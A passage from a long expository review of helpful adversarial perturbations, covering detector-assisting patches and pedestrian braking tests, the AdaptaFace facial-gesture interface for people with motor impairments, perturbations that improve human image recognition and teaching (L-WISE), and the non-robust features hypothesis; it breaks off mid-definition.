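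The detailed figures may not be fully reliable. Without any patch, Faster R-CNN scored 33.4 on people under frost in one experiment and 26.2 in the other. This gap is larger than the 6.1 points that the patch added in the first experiment. Si and colleagues don't explain it, but different photographs or a different strength of frost could be the reason. Comparisons within one experiment are therefore safer than comparisons between the two, including the comparison of the two kinds of training. In the tests with other corruptions, the figures for cups in fog, low contrast and strong brightness are almost identical to those for people, which is surely a copying error.

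The patches trained on clear pictures improved recall for most of the 15 kinds of corruption. They also helped when the whole picture was randomly rotated, stretched and shifted. Si and colleagues present these results as charts.

### Training on two detectors in turn

A raincoat, like a traffic sign, has to work for cars from many companies, which may use different detectors. Patches made with either Faster R-CNN or SSD did not work well on the other. Si and colleagues therefore made a patch with both, alternating between steps that lower Faster R-CNN's loss and steps that lower SSD's.

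The steps add up when the two detectors' gradients push a pixel value in the same direction, and roughly cancel when they push it in opposite directions. Both detectors have equal influence on every value because each step uses only the sign of the gradient. If the method averaged the two losses instead, the detector with the steeper loss could dominate. This might explain why alternation worked here, while averaging four classifiers' losses worked badly for the rival patch in the traffic-sign border tests. No direct comparison of the two approaches on detectors is available to confirm this.

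The resulting patch improved results on both detectors used to train it. More importantly, it helped three detectors that had played no part in making it: FCOS, RetinaNet and YOLOv5. The traffic-sign borders lacked this kind of test. Si and colleagues describe the improvements as drastic but report them only in charts.

Faster R-CNN alone may explain part of the improvement. Patches made using only Faster R-CNN already improved recall slightly on all three unseen detectors, while those made using only SSD transferred much worse. The standard public versions of all five detectors were trained on COCO, and those of Faster R-CNN, FCOS and RetinaNet also share an underlying image network, ResNet-50, which would make transfer among them easier. A carmaker's detector is trained on the company's own driving footage and may respond to different patterns, so these results are encouraging for public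 detectors but much weaker evidence that the patches would help detectors in cars.

### What lies behind the 30% gain in the real world

For the physical test, the researchers printed patches and attached them to cups, bottles, laptops and people. They filmed each category in four settings, with and without the patch, and took about 100 frames from each video. The people sat, did jumping jacks and stood partly hidden. The researchers counted an object as found if the detector's confidence was above 0.5 and its box fitted the object well enough.

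The reported gain of 30% is in percentage points and applies to frames with frost. The frost was simulated, using the ImageNet-C effect, and the patches had been trained with it. The next table averages the four settings.

| Object | Faster R-CNN, without → with patch | SSD, without → with patch |
|---|---|---|
| Cup | 5% → 36% | 4% → 21% |
| Person | 57% → 75% | 35% → 56% |
| Bottle | 35% → 76% | 8% → 51% |
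| Laptop | 10% → 37% | 11% → 49% |

The patch made much less difference on the same videos without frost. Faster R-CNN's average was already 96.9% and rose only to 97.3%, while SSD's rose from 81.2% to 87.9%.

Neighbouring frames of a video are nearly identical, so 100 frames provide far less evidence than 100 separate photographs. Counting settings is more sensible than counting frames. Under frost, SSD improved in all 16 combinations of object and setting. Faster R-CNN improved in 15 and already scored 100% in the other. Such a consistent result is very unlikely to be luck, although the gains ranged from 8 to 58 points.

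Si and colleagues didn't compare their patches with an ordinary sticker, a comparison also missing for the printed patches for toys and coffee pots. They also didn't test the clothing against a plain fluorescent vest, the obvious alternative. Simulated frost doesn't show what happens in real bad weather, and they name performance under natural changes in conditions as a question for future work.

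### A raincoat for other companies' cars

Making the patch requires white-box access to at least one detector. Si and colleagues suggest that someone might reverse-engineer the model in a self-driving car, or rely on the patch transferring from models they can access. Reverse-engineering the model in every car on the road is unrealistic, so the raincoat depends on transfer.

It also depends on the detectors staying much the same. A raincoat may last for years, while a carmaker can replace its detector with a software update and has no reason to check that an old pattern still works. Si and colleagues didn't test a patch on a later version of the same detector. An update may change a detector less than switching from Faster R-CNN to SSD would, so some of the benefit could survive. But it could also disappear without the wearer noticing, and the raincoat might then be worse than a plain one,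 because a pattern made for one model can make another perform worse, as the printed borders did.

Every experiment put the patches on real objects of the right category, so the experiments also did not test whether a patch causes false detections on other things, such as a "person" patch on a rubbish bin or on a coat hanging from a fence. The patches probably did not cause many false boxes elsewhere in the same photographs, because average precision rose. But training does not discourage false detections on other objects, because every copy of the "person" patch it uses is on a real person. A car that brakes hard because it mistakes a coat for a person could cause a crash.

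A patch might also affect people who aren't wearing one. Most detectors delete a box when it overlaps heavily with a higher-scoring box of the same class, to avoid reporting one object twice. If a patch greatly raises the score of one pedestrian's box, the detector could in principle delete the box around a person standing just behind. Si and colleagues found that recall still improved when only some objects had patches, but they say the effect on unpatched pedestrians needs checking in more realistic scenes.

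### How cars respond to ordinary reflective clothing

Several recent tests have measured how ordinary safety clothing affects automatic emergency braking, which stops a car when its sensors detect a person ahead. Kidd and Spivey (2025), in *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, drove three 2023 cars at 40 km/h towards a moving dummy at night. The dummy wore black clothes, white clothes, a reflective jacket over black, or black with reflective strips on the limbs and joints. Such strips help human drivers quickly recognise the pattern of a walking person.

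The table shows the average reduction in speed with dipped headlights and the street lighting recommended by the US government. The figures come from *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which ran the study.

| Car | Black | White | Reflective jacket | Reflective strips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda CR-V | 39% | 62% | 0% | 0% |
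| Mazda CX-5 | 84% | 32% | 62% | 0% |
| Subaru Forester | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The Honda and the Mazda did not slow for the dummy with strips under any lighting. Kidd and Spivey suggest that the system may detect strips on black clothing as separate pieces instead of a whole person. The Honda performed worse with the jacket, but on an unlit road the Mazda cut its speed by 53% with the jacket, compared with 30% without it.

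The strips were on black clothing, whereas road workers wear theirs on fluorescent fabric. *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025), by the American motoring association AAA, reports tests of four cars from the 2024 and 2025 model years. The test dummy wore the fluorescent shirt and trousers that many US road workers wear. By day, the clothing did no harm and sometimes helped. At night, its effect ranged from better avoidance to a complete loss of detection, depending on the car.

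Newer cars still have this problem. In October 2026, the German motoring club ADAC published a test of six cars in the dark. mobiFlip's *ADAC-Studie* (2026) reports that all six recognised an adult in an ordinary warning vest in time. But WinFuture's *ADAC schlägt Alarm* (2026) reports that they often failed to recognise people in strongly reflective clothing in time, and that children were at particular risk.

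These results support the premise of the angelic raincoat, since clothing designed for human eyes can fail to help machines detect the wearer. They also show that such a raincoat would be hard to design. The same jacket helped with one car and hurt with another, though neither effect was intended. The failures happened at night, when headlights on reflective material can produce glare unlike anything in most COCO photographs. Two of the three systems that Kidd and Spivey tested used radar as well as cameras, and a printed pattern computed from camera images can't be expected to make a person easier to detect by radar.

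AAA's results also indicate how fast these systems change. In its 2019 tests, none of the cars avoided the dummy at night. In 2025, with the dummy in standard clothing, the cars avoided it in 60% of runs. A pattern fitted to the 2019 cars would have had to keep working despite the changes behind that improvement to be useful in 2025.

### Whether pedestrians should have to adapt

Some people object to making pedestrians responsible for being detected. Streetsblog USA's *Alarming Report Shows that Two Auto-Braking Systems Can't See People* (2025) criticises government agencies that "lay the onus on them for their own safety". In the same article, Kidd says he hopes carmakers will improve their systems to respond to pedestrians whatever they are wearing. The Subaru's results show that this is possible, at least for the clothes he tested. He still advises people to wear reflective strips at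 night, because human drivers respond to them.

Greg Brannon, AAA's director of automotive research, says in Streetsblog USA's *'Embarrassment': Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Still Flawed at Night* (2025) that carmakers have become good at passing the standard tests, but that their systems do less well outside them. He wants regulators to test more at night and with dummies in high-visibility clothing, and also calls for better lighting and safer roads. Kidd and Spivey likewise warn that standard dummies, which at IIHS wear a black shirt and blue trousers, may encourage narrow designs.

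The objection seems right for the general public. Most people won't buy a special raincoat, and children and visitors can't be expected to know about it. A better detector protects all of them, and an update can deliver it to many cars at once. Carmakers are also working on recognising people from their bodies. road.cc's *New patent enables driverless taxis to brake or swerve* (2026) describes a Waymo patent application for a system that uses cameras and laser sensors to read body posture so that a car can respond when a pedestrian or cyclist falls.

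Special clothing makes more sense for road workers and emergency crews, whose employers already issue clothing made to a published standard. Even for them, a pattern computed from one company's detector would be unreliable. A standards body could instead publish a fixed design for every carmaker to train and test on, as a road authority could with redesigned signs.

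## Helping a camera interface read the faces of people with motor impairments

People who can't use their hands reliably can control a phone or computer with their faces. A camera films the user, a recogniser identifies a movement such as a smile or a raised eyebrow, and the software treats it as a click or a swipe. Recognisers work best on standard movements, which some users can't make. Weak muscles may produce only a slight smile, or one side of the face may not move.

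Zhang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, filmed 11 people with motor impairments and 11 without, each making 37 gestures. OpenFace 3.0, a free program for analysing faces, recognised 53.9% of the gestures in the first group and 77.0% in the second. Google's MediaPipe recognised 56.2% and 74.8%. Recognition failed most often on small, lopsided and slow movements. When people with motor impairments disagreed with the program, they usually believed they had made a gesture that it had missed.

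One remedy is to retrain the recogniser on recordings of the user, but recording is tiring and the retrained recogniser may not stay accurate. *Toward Fairness in AI for People with Disabilities* (2019) points out that fatigue and the timing of medication can change how someone moves within a single day. In November 2026, the same group from Bristol and Beijing presented a system that alters the camera picture instead of the recogniser. The system, described in *AdaptaFace* (Zhang, Gu and colleagues, 2026), uses PGD to push each video frame towards an answer that the recogniser can already give.

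### One frame through the system

OpenFace describes a face in terms of action units, which are small movements of particular facial muscles. Action unit 12, for example, pulls up the corners of the lips. The program gives each action unit a score, and an application can link a high score to a command.

The user first registers a gesture by recording it and choosing a command. The system stores the action-unit scores for that gesture and gives it a target, which is one of the recogniser's existing outputs. Suppose a user registers a pout to mean "click", and the application already treats action unit 12 as a click. Action unit 12 then becomes the target for the pout. When a new frame arrives, five things happen:

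1. The system computes eight action-unit scores for the frame.
2. It finds the registered gesture whose stored scores are closest to these eight. The Euclidean distance must be no more than 0.5.
3. If the same gesture has been the closest for three frames in a row, the system retrieves its target.
4. PGD alters the frame to raise the target's score.
5. The unchanged recogniser receives the altered frame, and the application carries out the command linked to its output.

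The fourth step is the helpful version of PGD, with action unit 12 in place of a correct label. The gradients come from a proxy, a model that stands in for the recogniser. The offline tests used a budget ε of 8/255, a step size α of 3/255, and three PGD steps from a random starting point. Three steps can move a pixel value by at most 9/255, so a value that starts unchanged can reach the limit, but one that starts 8/255 in the wrong direction can get only 1/255 in the right direction. More steps would take longer, and the system has to keep up with live video. On a laptop with an RTX 3060 graphics card, the system took less than 80 milliseconds per frame.

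In this example, the recogniser labels a pouting face as having raised lip corners, which is a successful targeted attack by the usual definition. It helps the user only because the wrong label triggers the command they want.

### The study with 16 users

Sixteen adults with motor impairments tried the system from home, using their own phones or computers. They swiped, clicked, zoomed in and zoomed out with AdaptaFace and with a baseline, OpenFace 3.0 at its default thresholds. They did each task five times in each of four modes with each system, which gives 160 planned repetitions per person and 2,560 in total.

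| Measure | Baseline | AdaptaFace |
|---|---|---|
| Repetitions completed | 59.7% | 90.5% |
| Time per set of five | 16.6 s | 13.4 s |
| Perceived control (1 to 5) | 3.15 | 4.27 |
| Usability (0 to 100) | 47.3 | 70.8 |
| Workload (lower is better) | 5.61 | 4.21 |

In the group's statistical model, AdaptaFace roughly tripled the odds that a participant completed all five repetitions. The researchers varied which system participants used first, so practice is unlikely to explain the difference. The usability and workload scores are weaker evidence, because participants gave them at the end of the session, knowing which system they were rating.

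The modes differ in who chooses the gesture and how the gesture gets its target. In the two "enhancement" modes, the gesture is one the interface already supports, while in the two "extension" modes, users invent their own.

| Mode | Gesture | Target | Baseline | AdaptaFace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed Enhancement | Set by the interface | Set in advance | 77.3% | 94.8% |
| Matched Enhancement | Chosen from the supported set | Best match, found by the system | 77.6% | 92.7% |
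| Fixed Extension | Invented by the user | Fixed at registration | 27.9% | 82.4% |
| Matched Extension | Invented by the user | Best match, found by the system | 55.8% | 91.9% |

Invented gestures gained most, by 54.5 and 36.1 percentage points, compared with 17.5 and 15.1 for supported ones. Zhang and colleagues treat this gap as descriptive because they found no significant difference between modes in how much AdaptaFace helped in their models.

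The gains are also large because the baseline, the plain recogniser, was almost bound to do poorly. If someone sticks out their tongue and the target is a raised lip corner, it can succeed only by mistaking one movement for the other. It did twice as well in Matched Extension, presumably because the system had picked the output that the recogniser was already closest to giving.

Participants used these modes to build small personal sets of gestures. Pouting was the most popular, and its completion rate rose from 34% to 92%. The rate for closing both eyes rose less, from 15% to 66%. One participant liked to switch to another expression when she got tired of the first.

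The enhancement modes make a fairer comparison, but the baseline is still at a disadvantage because it uses default thresholds. If a user's smile is slight, the obvious fix is to lower the score at which a smile counts. Google's open-source Project Gameface already supports this, since it uses scores for facial expressions and lets developers set a separate threshold for each one (Singh and Cameron, 2024, *Project Gameface launches on Android*). Personal thresholds might have produced much of the 15 to 18 point gain without altering any images.

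Lower thresholds would also cause more accidental commands, perhaps more than AdaptaFace does. But Zhang and colleagues don't report how often either system acted on movements the user hadn't meant as commands, so a system that responded to every movement could have scored well on completion.

### Steering a recogniser offline

The offline tests show more directly how the perturbation affects a recogniser. Zhang and colleagues used Aff-Wild2, a large collection of face videos filmed in everyday conditions and labelled with action units (facial movements). In some tests, the face already showed the target movement, and the perturbation was meant to strengthen it. In others, the face showed a different movement, which the perturbation was meant to replace with the target. The table shows how often the target had the highest score, without and with the perturbation. OpenGraphAU is a second recogniser.

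| Perturbation made with | Scored by | Target present | Target absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenFace | OpenFace | 38.5% → 78.6% | 4.0% → 59.2% |
| OpenGraphAU | OpenGraphAU | 45.5% → 71.8% | 1.7% → 43.9% |
| OpenGraphAU | OpenFace | 30.2% → 34.8% | 5.8% → 8.1% |

Random perturbations barely changed the scores, so the effect depends on optimising the pattern. Almost all of it disappears when the pattern is made using a different model, much as the borders for traffic signs failed to transfer between image classifiers. Unlike those borders, though, the perturbations didn't make the second recogniser worse on average.

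Even when the same model generated the perturbation and classified the result, an absent target ranked first only 59.2% of the time, while participants completed 82% to 92% of repetitions with invented gestures. The figures measure different things, since a live system can succeed on any frame and participants could strengthen the perturbation. Some of the invented gestures may also have been close to their targets already.

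### Whether the perturbation adds anything to the matcher

AdaptaFace has to label each live frame itself, which the matcher does in the third step, before PGD changes any pixels. The known-label objection therefore applies in full, because the perturbation gives the recogniser a label that the system already has.

When AdaptaFace triggers the right command on a frame, either the matcher has confirmed a registered gesture or the recogniser has responded to the unaltered picture. A simpler program could send the command in either case, without a perturbation. It would catch the same frames, as well as any where the matcher was right but PGD failed to raise the target's score enough. It should therefore do at least as well if completion is the only measure.

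The recogniser could in principle reject frames that the matcher got wrong, but PGD alters frames to get them past this check. Whether a frame passes therefore depends largely on how easily PGD can steer it, and only indirectly on what the user meant.

As configured in the study, the matcher compared only eight scores, one frame at a time, so it ignored how a movement unfolds. It still confirmed a gesture at least once in 95.6% of the sets of five repetitions with AdaptaFace, though this isn't a success rate for single repetitions. The typical distance was 0.11, well inside the limit of 0.5. If the eight scores came from the same OpenFace model, as seems likely, the recogniser's output already contained enough information to tell many of these gestures apart, and the obstacle was the fixed thresholds and the fixed list of outputs.

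Zhang and colleagues compared the whole of AdaptaFace with plain OpenFace but did not test it with individual components removed, so the study doesn't show how much each one contributed. They list this as a limitation. They also acknowledge that they used the same OpenFace-based model to make the perturbations and score the altered frames. This white-box access is the most favourable condition possible.

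A fair test would run three versions on the same recordings: OpenFace with personal thresholds, the matcher sending commands directly, and the full system. It would need to count accidental commands as well as completed ones. The first version would show whether users need a matcher for gestures the recogniser already supports, and the second would show whether PGD improves the results.

### The authors' replies, and the direct route

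Zhang and colleagues answer part of this objection. If the perturbation is switched off and the matcher's answer isn't used, the recogniser receives the same picture as in the baseline, so matching alone can't change the recogniser's output. This is true, but the objection concerns cases where the matcher's answer is used.

The AdaptaFace paper accepts that such a matcher could work. It calls direct triggering "a valid and potentially simpler option" where an application accepts commands from other software. AdaptaFace is meant for cases where a developer can intercept the camera picture but can't change the recogniser or how its outputs lead to commands. The paper says future work should compare the two approaches.

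The reply is reasonable, but the cases it covers seem rare. The developer also needs a proxy that behaves like the application's recogniser, and in the offline tests a proxy of a different design helped little. They may not know which recogniser a closed application contains. If the application is open, they could probably read the recogniser's scores and send the command themselves. The method best suits a closed application built on a known public recogniser, because the developer could then run their own copy to compute the gradients.

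Instead of perturbing the camera picture, the developer might be able to replace it briefly with a stored picture of a face making the target movement, once the matcher has identified the gesture. Most recognisers should classify a clear photograph of a smile as a smile, so this would need no gradients and no matching proxy. A perturbation, however, leaves the rest of the picture intact, which matters if the application also follows the user's head or shows the video to other people. Zhang and colleagues didn't test replacing the picture.

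People can already control phones directly with facial gestures. Easterseals Tech's *Camera Switches* (2025) describes an Android feature that lets people scan through the screen and select items with six gestures, such as a smile or a look to the left. Google's *Two new tools that make your phone even more accessible* shows that users can adjust how large each gesture must be, and introduces Project Activate, an app in which one facial gesture can speak a phrase or make a call. Project Gameface uses Android's accessibility service, which can carry out actions such as "Home" and "Back" for the whole phone, so individual apps don't need to add their own support for facial gestures.

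Direct triggering still depends on a good matcher, which can be hard to build. *Giving Meaning to Movements* (Kabir, Redmon and colleagues, 2026) presents AllyAAC, a system that turns personal arm and hand gestures into speech. A motion sensor on the wrist records the movement, and a phone speaks the message linked to it, such as "I'm hungry". In a field study with 14 participants, simple template matching gave an F1 score below 60%. (F1 combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of real gestures that the system detects.) Neural networks trained for each user scored above 85% and needed 3 to 20 labelled examples of each gesture.

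The task may have been easier for AdaptaFace's simple matcher than everyday use would be, because participants were performing set tasks with gestures they had just recorded or reviewed. The people who helped design AllyAAC wanted a gesture to cancel a mistake and a button to pause recognition, because their hands also move in ordinary conversation. Faces move in conversation too. AdaptaFace requires three matching frames and lets users set a pause between commands, but Zhang and colleagues didn't systematically vary lighting or head position, or follow anyone over a longer period as they tired.

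Another option is a recogniser trained on more gestures. *FaceGest* (2025) provides training videos of 13 gestures chosen for controlling devices, including double blinks and pursed lips. This would help users whose preferred movements are on the list, though a recogniser trained on other people's faces may still miss a faint or lopsided version. In their earlier audit, Zhang and colleagues recommended personalising recognisers with 5 to 10 samples from each user. That isn't much more work than registering gestures for AdaptaFace, which also needs recordings of any gestures users invent.

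### Altering speech for a fixed model

Zhang and colleagues suggest extending their method to speech. A user who can't pronounce the words in a fixed list of voice commands could register other sounds, and the system would alter each sound so that it is recognised as one of those words. The matcher would again have to identify the sound before the system could alter it, so the same objection would apply.

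Researchers have avoided this problem with sound by using a technique called reprogramming, which learns one change to the input that suits a fixed model and applies it to every recording. *TranSpeech* (2022) describes earlier work by Yen and colleagues that used reprogramming to adapt a trained spoken-command recogniser to settings with little training data.

*An Investigation of Reprogramming for Cross-Language Adaptation in Speaker Verification Systems* (2024) explains the method for a model that checks who is speaking. Training finds a set of numbers to attach to the beginning and end of each sound recording so that the model works better in a new language. It also adjusts a small classifier placed after the model, but leaves the model's own weights fixed. The method uses labels only during training. Afterwards, every recording gets the same numbers, so the added sound can't reveal who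 is speaking.

Reprogramming can also work without access to the model's gradients, but it is slower. *Efficient Black-Box Speaker Verification Model Adaptation with Reprogramming and Backend Learning* (2023) notes that estimating a gradient from the model's outputs takes more than ten runs of the model for each update. That is tolerable during training, which happens once. AdaptaFace computes a new perturbation for every frame, so estimating gradients this way would probably make it too slow for live video.

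Other researchers adapt the model to dysarthric speech, which motor impairments make hard to understand. *Analyzing Speech Condition Effects in Dysarthric ASR* (2026) reports tests on Mandarin speech in which researchers added a small set of trainable weights to one layer of a recogniser at a time. Of the layers tested, the middle ones gave the largest improvements. This method requires access to the model's weights, which a developer working with a closed application wouldn't have.

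A reprogrammed version of AdaptaFace would learn a single change for each user from a few labelled recordings and apply it to every frame, with no matcher. This might not work, because Kim and colleagues found that one pattern rarely helps an ordinary network across many images and several classes. But if it raised completion without causing more accidental commands, the improvement would clearly be due to the altered picture.

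## Perturbations that help people recognise images

The examples so far tested altered images only on neural networks. Showing the images to people as well tests whether a pattern computed from a network also changes what people see. If it changes only the network's answer, the network is probably relying on something that people hardly use.

### Patterns from ordinary networks

Elsayed and colleagues ran an early experiment of this kind in 2018, using adversarial attacks. They optimised each perturbation against ten networks at once. They gave each network an initial layer that blurred the picture increasingly towards the edges, roughly as the eye does. Pixel values could change by up to 32 of 255 brightness steps, enough for people to notice. The 38 participants saw each picture for about 63 milliseconds, followed by flashes of random black-and-white patterns, and then chose between two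 classes, such as cat and dog.

Any strong pattern can make a picture harder to read, so as a control, Elsayed and colleagues turned each perturbation upside down before adding it. This kept its strength but matched it with the wrong parts of the picture. In another test, participants had to choose between two wrong answers, such as cat and dog for an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog". They chose the perturbation's target class more often than chance.

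*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports that the perturbations raised the error rate of the 38 participants in this experiment by 4 to 9 percentage points compared with the upside-down versions. When 50 other people classified cats and dogs with no time limit, they still made more errors on the perturbed pictures (13.5% against 8.9%). Some of the effect may therefore come from the pattern covering useful details.

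In the same study, 389 people saw two versions of a photograph side by side, one perturbed to look more like its true class to a group of networks and the other to look less like it. They had unlimited time to choose which looked more like a cat, for example. They picked the version perturbed towards its true class about 54% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. That version might have just looked sharper, although other experiments in the study that controlled for this found similarly small effects. None of the experiments shows that it was easier to recognise than the original photograph.

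Networks respond to the perturbations far more strongly than people do. In one of these experiments, with changes of at most two brightness steps, people's choices followed the perturbation 52% of the time, compared with 85.3% for a network that was not used to make it.

Psychologists had already disagreed about how much human and machine vision have in common. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, found that people could often anticipate the label a machine would give to an adversarial image. Dujmović and colleagues (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, replied that the agreement was weak and seemed to come from educated guesses based on superficial features such as colour. Agreement fell to near chance when they controlled for the choice of images and answer options.

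### Steering people with robust models

The effects are much larger when the perturbation comes from a robust model. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with three robust versions. They used PGD to push photographs away from their true class or towards a chosen wrong one. Then 119 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk viewed the resulting images for 200 milliseconds each and classified each one as one of nine kinds of animal.

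The Euclidean distance between the original and altered pictures could be at most 30, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. For comparison, two ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart, and random noise of size 30 doesn't stop people recognising an object. If the change were spread evenly over all 150,528 values, a distance of 30 would alter each by about 20 brightness steps, less than the limit Elsayed and colleagues used.

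With perturbations made using the best robust model, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original animal. When the perturbations were designed to make people see a particular wrong animal, people chose that animal 60% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. Blending in a real photograph of the target animal, with the same limit on how much the image could change, had almost no effect. Perturbations made using the ordinary network disrupted people's answers only slightly and couldn't make them choose the target animal.

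The robust model can still be steered because it was trained to resist changes only up to a distance of 3, and the perturbations were ten times larger. Perturbations of that size change people's answers as well as the model's. People needed perturbations about twice as large as a second robust network did to be disrupted equally often, so the match between people and models isn't exact.

In *Fooling the primate brain with minimal, targeted image manipulation*, Yuan and colleagues (2020) also guided such changes with a model fitted to recordings from face-selective neurons in monkeys. The changes altered how people categorised images more than half the time, while attacks made for ordinary networks were generally ineffective.

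### Why robust gradients look meaningful

When magnified, an ordinary network's perturbation usually looks like coloured static, while a robust model's perturbation follows outlines and adds features such as fur, eyes or wing markings. Both are calculated the same way, so they must differ because the models respond to different things.

Ordinary training does little to control how a network's class score changes when changes to an image take it off the data manifold, the set of realistic photographs. The score can therefore depend on thousands of faint pixel combinations that hardly vary between real photographs, and the gradient adds them all together.

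Adversarial training searches for these sensitivities and penalises them. The model can become less sensitive to static without losing much accuracy, because static rarely distinguishes one real animal from another, but it must still respond to the differences between a cat's face and a dog's to tell them apart. The remaining gradient therefore points mostly from one plausible photograph towards another, and people can interpret that change.

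Srinivas and Bordt (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, formalised this argument by showing that if a model is more robust to changes off the sheet than to changes along it, its gradients lie approximately on the sheet. They confirmed the pattern in models made robust by three methods, including adversarial training with PGD. They also found that a model can become so robust that it is insensitive to useful differences as well.

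That fits Gaziv and colleagues' finding that a model trained to resist changes up to a distance of 3 influenced people more efficiently than models trained with distances of 1 or 10.

### Making photographs easier to recognise

Talbot, Kreiman and colleagues (2024), in *L-WISE*, turned this method from misleading people to helping them. Their group included Gaziv and DiCarlo. Instead of lowering the loss, they raised the correct class's score directly:

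choose δ, no longer than ε, to maximise: score of correct class − α · (average score of competing classes)

Here the length of δ is its Euclidean norm, and α sets how strongly to suppress the other classes. The gradient of cross-entropy loss is almost zero once the model is confident, but a person may still struggle to see an animal that the model is already sure of. In a test with 20 people, raising the score improved their accuracy more than lowering the loss did within the same budget.

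In the main test, 62 people sorted photographs into 16 kinds of animal after seeing each for 17 milliseconds. Their accuracy rose from 75% on the originals to 84% on photographs altered by a distance of 20, and the gains were larger for difficult photographs. Three standard ways of improving contrast and lighting, including the automatic setting in Adobe Lightroom, did not significantly change accuracy, even though they altered the photographs more.

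Talbot and colleagues also tried several guide models in this task. Perturbations from an ordinary ResNet-50 had a negligible effect on people. Perturbations from a robust vision transformer, which has a very different design from ResNet-50, helped about as much as those from the robust ResNet-50. This suggests that robust training matters more than architecture.

The nine-point gain is open to the known-label objection, because Gaziv and colleagues showed that a robust model can make people report a chosen animal even when the starting image is pure noise. The perturbations meant to help people also changed what a few of the photographs showed. In one, the outline of an extra antelope appeared in the foreground, and in another, the buffalo behind an antelope became blurred or almost vanished. Some of the gain may therefore come from people recognising the added evidence instead of seeing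 the original animal better.

### Teaching people to recognise moths and skin lesions

A teaching experiment avoids this objection, because the final test can use unaltered images. Talbot and colleagues taught beginners to distinguish four species of moth, four kinds of skin lesion, or two kinds of colon tissue. Each person classified 128 training images and learned the right answer after each one. They then classified 40 new, unaltered images without feedback.

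The full method, L-WISE, changed the training in two ways. It altered the images to make their classes clearer, starting with a distance of 8 and halving it after each block of 16 images. It also began with images that the robust model scored as easy and gradually added harder ones. Neither change applied to the last two blocks. Most conditions had about 30 participants, and all the experiments together, including the animal tests, had 521.

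The table gives accuracy on the final test and the average length of training. Guessing would score 25%. In the "shuffled" versions, the researchers mixed up the order of the images in the first six blocks, so that training no longer went from easy to hard.

| Training | Moths | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images | 47%, 14.0 min | 38%, 13.5 min |
| Altered images | 58%, 11.8 min | 45%, 13.1 min |
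| Altered images, shuffled | 53%, 15.1 min | 39%, 13.3 min |
| Easier images first | 49%, 13.9 min | 44%, 11.5 min |
| Easier images, shuffled | 58%, 12.6 min | 45%, 11.0 min |
| Both (L-WISE) | 60%, 11.1 min | 47%, 10.5 min |

For colon tissue, where guessing would score 50%, L-WISE raised accuracy from about 64% to 68% and shortened training by 22%. Across the three tasks, accuracy rose by about 4 to 13 percentage points. Talbot and colleagues report these gains as 33% to 72% because they divide each gain by the control group's margin above chance.

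What people learned from the altered images carried over to ordinary ones. In the moth photographs, for instance, the perturbation enlarged a distinctive spot on the wings of one species, which may have shown learners where to look. But choosing easier photographs and leaving them unaltered worked about as well. Combining the two methods saved time but did not improve accuracy significantly over the better method alone. The perturbation would therefore be most useful where a teacher has too few clear examples to choose from.

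Stronger alterations are not always better. In a pilot with skin lesions, the distance started at 20 and the alterations gave no significant benefit on the final test. Accuracy fell suddenly once the alterations stopped, and Talbot and colleagues suspect that participants had learned exaggerated features. Large perturbations also made harmless moles look like smooth, uniform blobs, hiding how much real moles vary. Most of the skin images came from people with pale skin, so the method might teach learners to expect melanoma to look as it does on pale skin.

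The teaching tasks didn't include images altered by an ordinary network, so the evidence that robustness matters comes from the animal test. They also measured learning straight after training, in people recruited online who had no professional reason to learn.

*Emulating and Enhancing Human Visual Perception and Learning with Image-Computable Models* (Talbot, 2026) describes a later randomised trial with first-year pathology residents, who are doctors starting to specialise in diagnosing disease from tissue. The assistance improved learning and retention, but the benefits depended on the task. In a separate experiment, the order of the images mainly helped with easy test cases, while altering the images improved performance on difficult ones. Talbot used a single optimisation step to alter the images, which reduced the risk of adding features that weren't in the tissue.

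### How far people and robust models agree

A perturbation that makes people more accurate must strengthen something they use or weaken something that misleads them. The robust models' perturbations therefore can't consist only of non-robust features, the fragile patterns that people don't notice. They also draw on patterns that people use, for example by enlarging a wing spot or making the edge of a melanoma more irregular. The ordinary network's perturbations hardly helped people, so most of their effect on networks probably doesn't come from patterns that people use.

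Robust models don't necessarily classify images the way people do. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures, each of which two robust classifiers assigned to different classes. Sixty people then chose between the two classes.

Each of the four classifiers matched people's choices between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time, while the majority view of other participants matched them at least 85% of the time. Every answer had to agree with exactly one of the two competing classifiers, so the average across all four was bound to be 50%. The classifiers' figures therefore show only that none of them was noticeably closer to people than its rivals.

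Results from 17 other robust models, which were not used to make the pictures, are a better guide to the general gap between models and people. These models agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, while participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. The pictures were still chosen to make robust models disagree, so agreement on ordinary photographs could be much higher.

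Reznik and colleagues explain that adversarial training directly controls a model's answers only close to its training photographs. A helpful perturbation can move a picture well beyond that range, as those in the animal test did. Among the 17 models, those with higher accuracy under attack didn't tend to agree more closely with people, so a robustness score can't replace testing the altered pictures on human viewers.

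## The experiments behind the idea of non-robust features

Perturbations made with ordinary networks can change a network's answer almost at will but hardly affect people. Many researchers saw this as a defect of the networks, caused by too little training data or by the geometry of inputs with thousands of dimensions. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argued that much of this vulnerability comes from the data. In their view, photographs of cats contain faint patterns that photographs of dogs lack. People don't notice these patterns, but a network trained only for accuracy will use them because they also predict the labels of new photographs. A perturbation changes the network's answer by altering these patterns.

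### Useful features and robustly useful features

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function that takes an image and returns a number. A feature could measure how furry an animal looks, or add up thousands of pixel values with weights that no person would think of choosing. Their definitions use two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, and they rescale every feature to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data.

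A feature f is useful if it agrees with the label on average:

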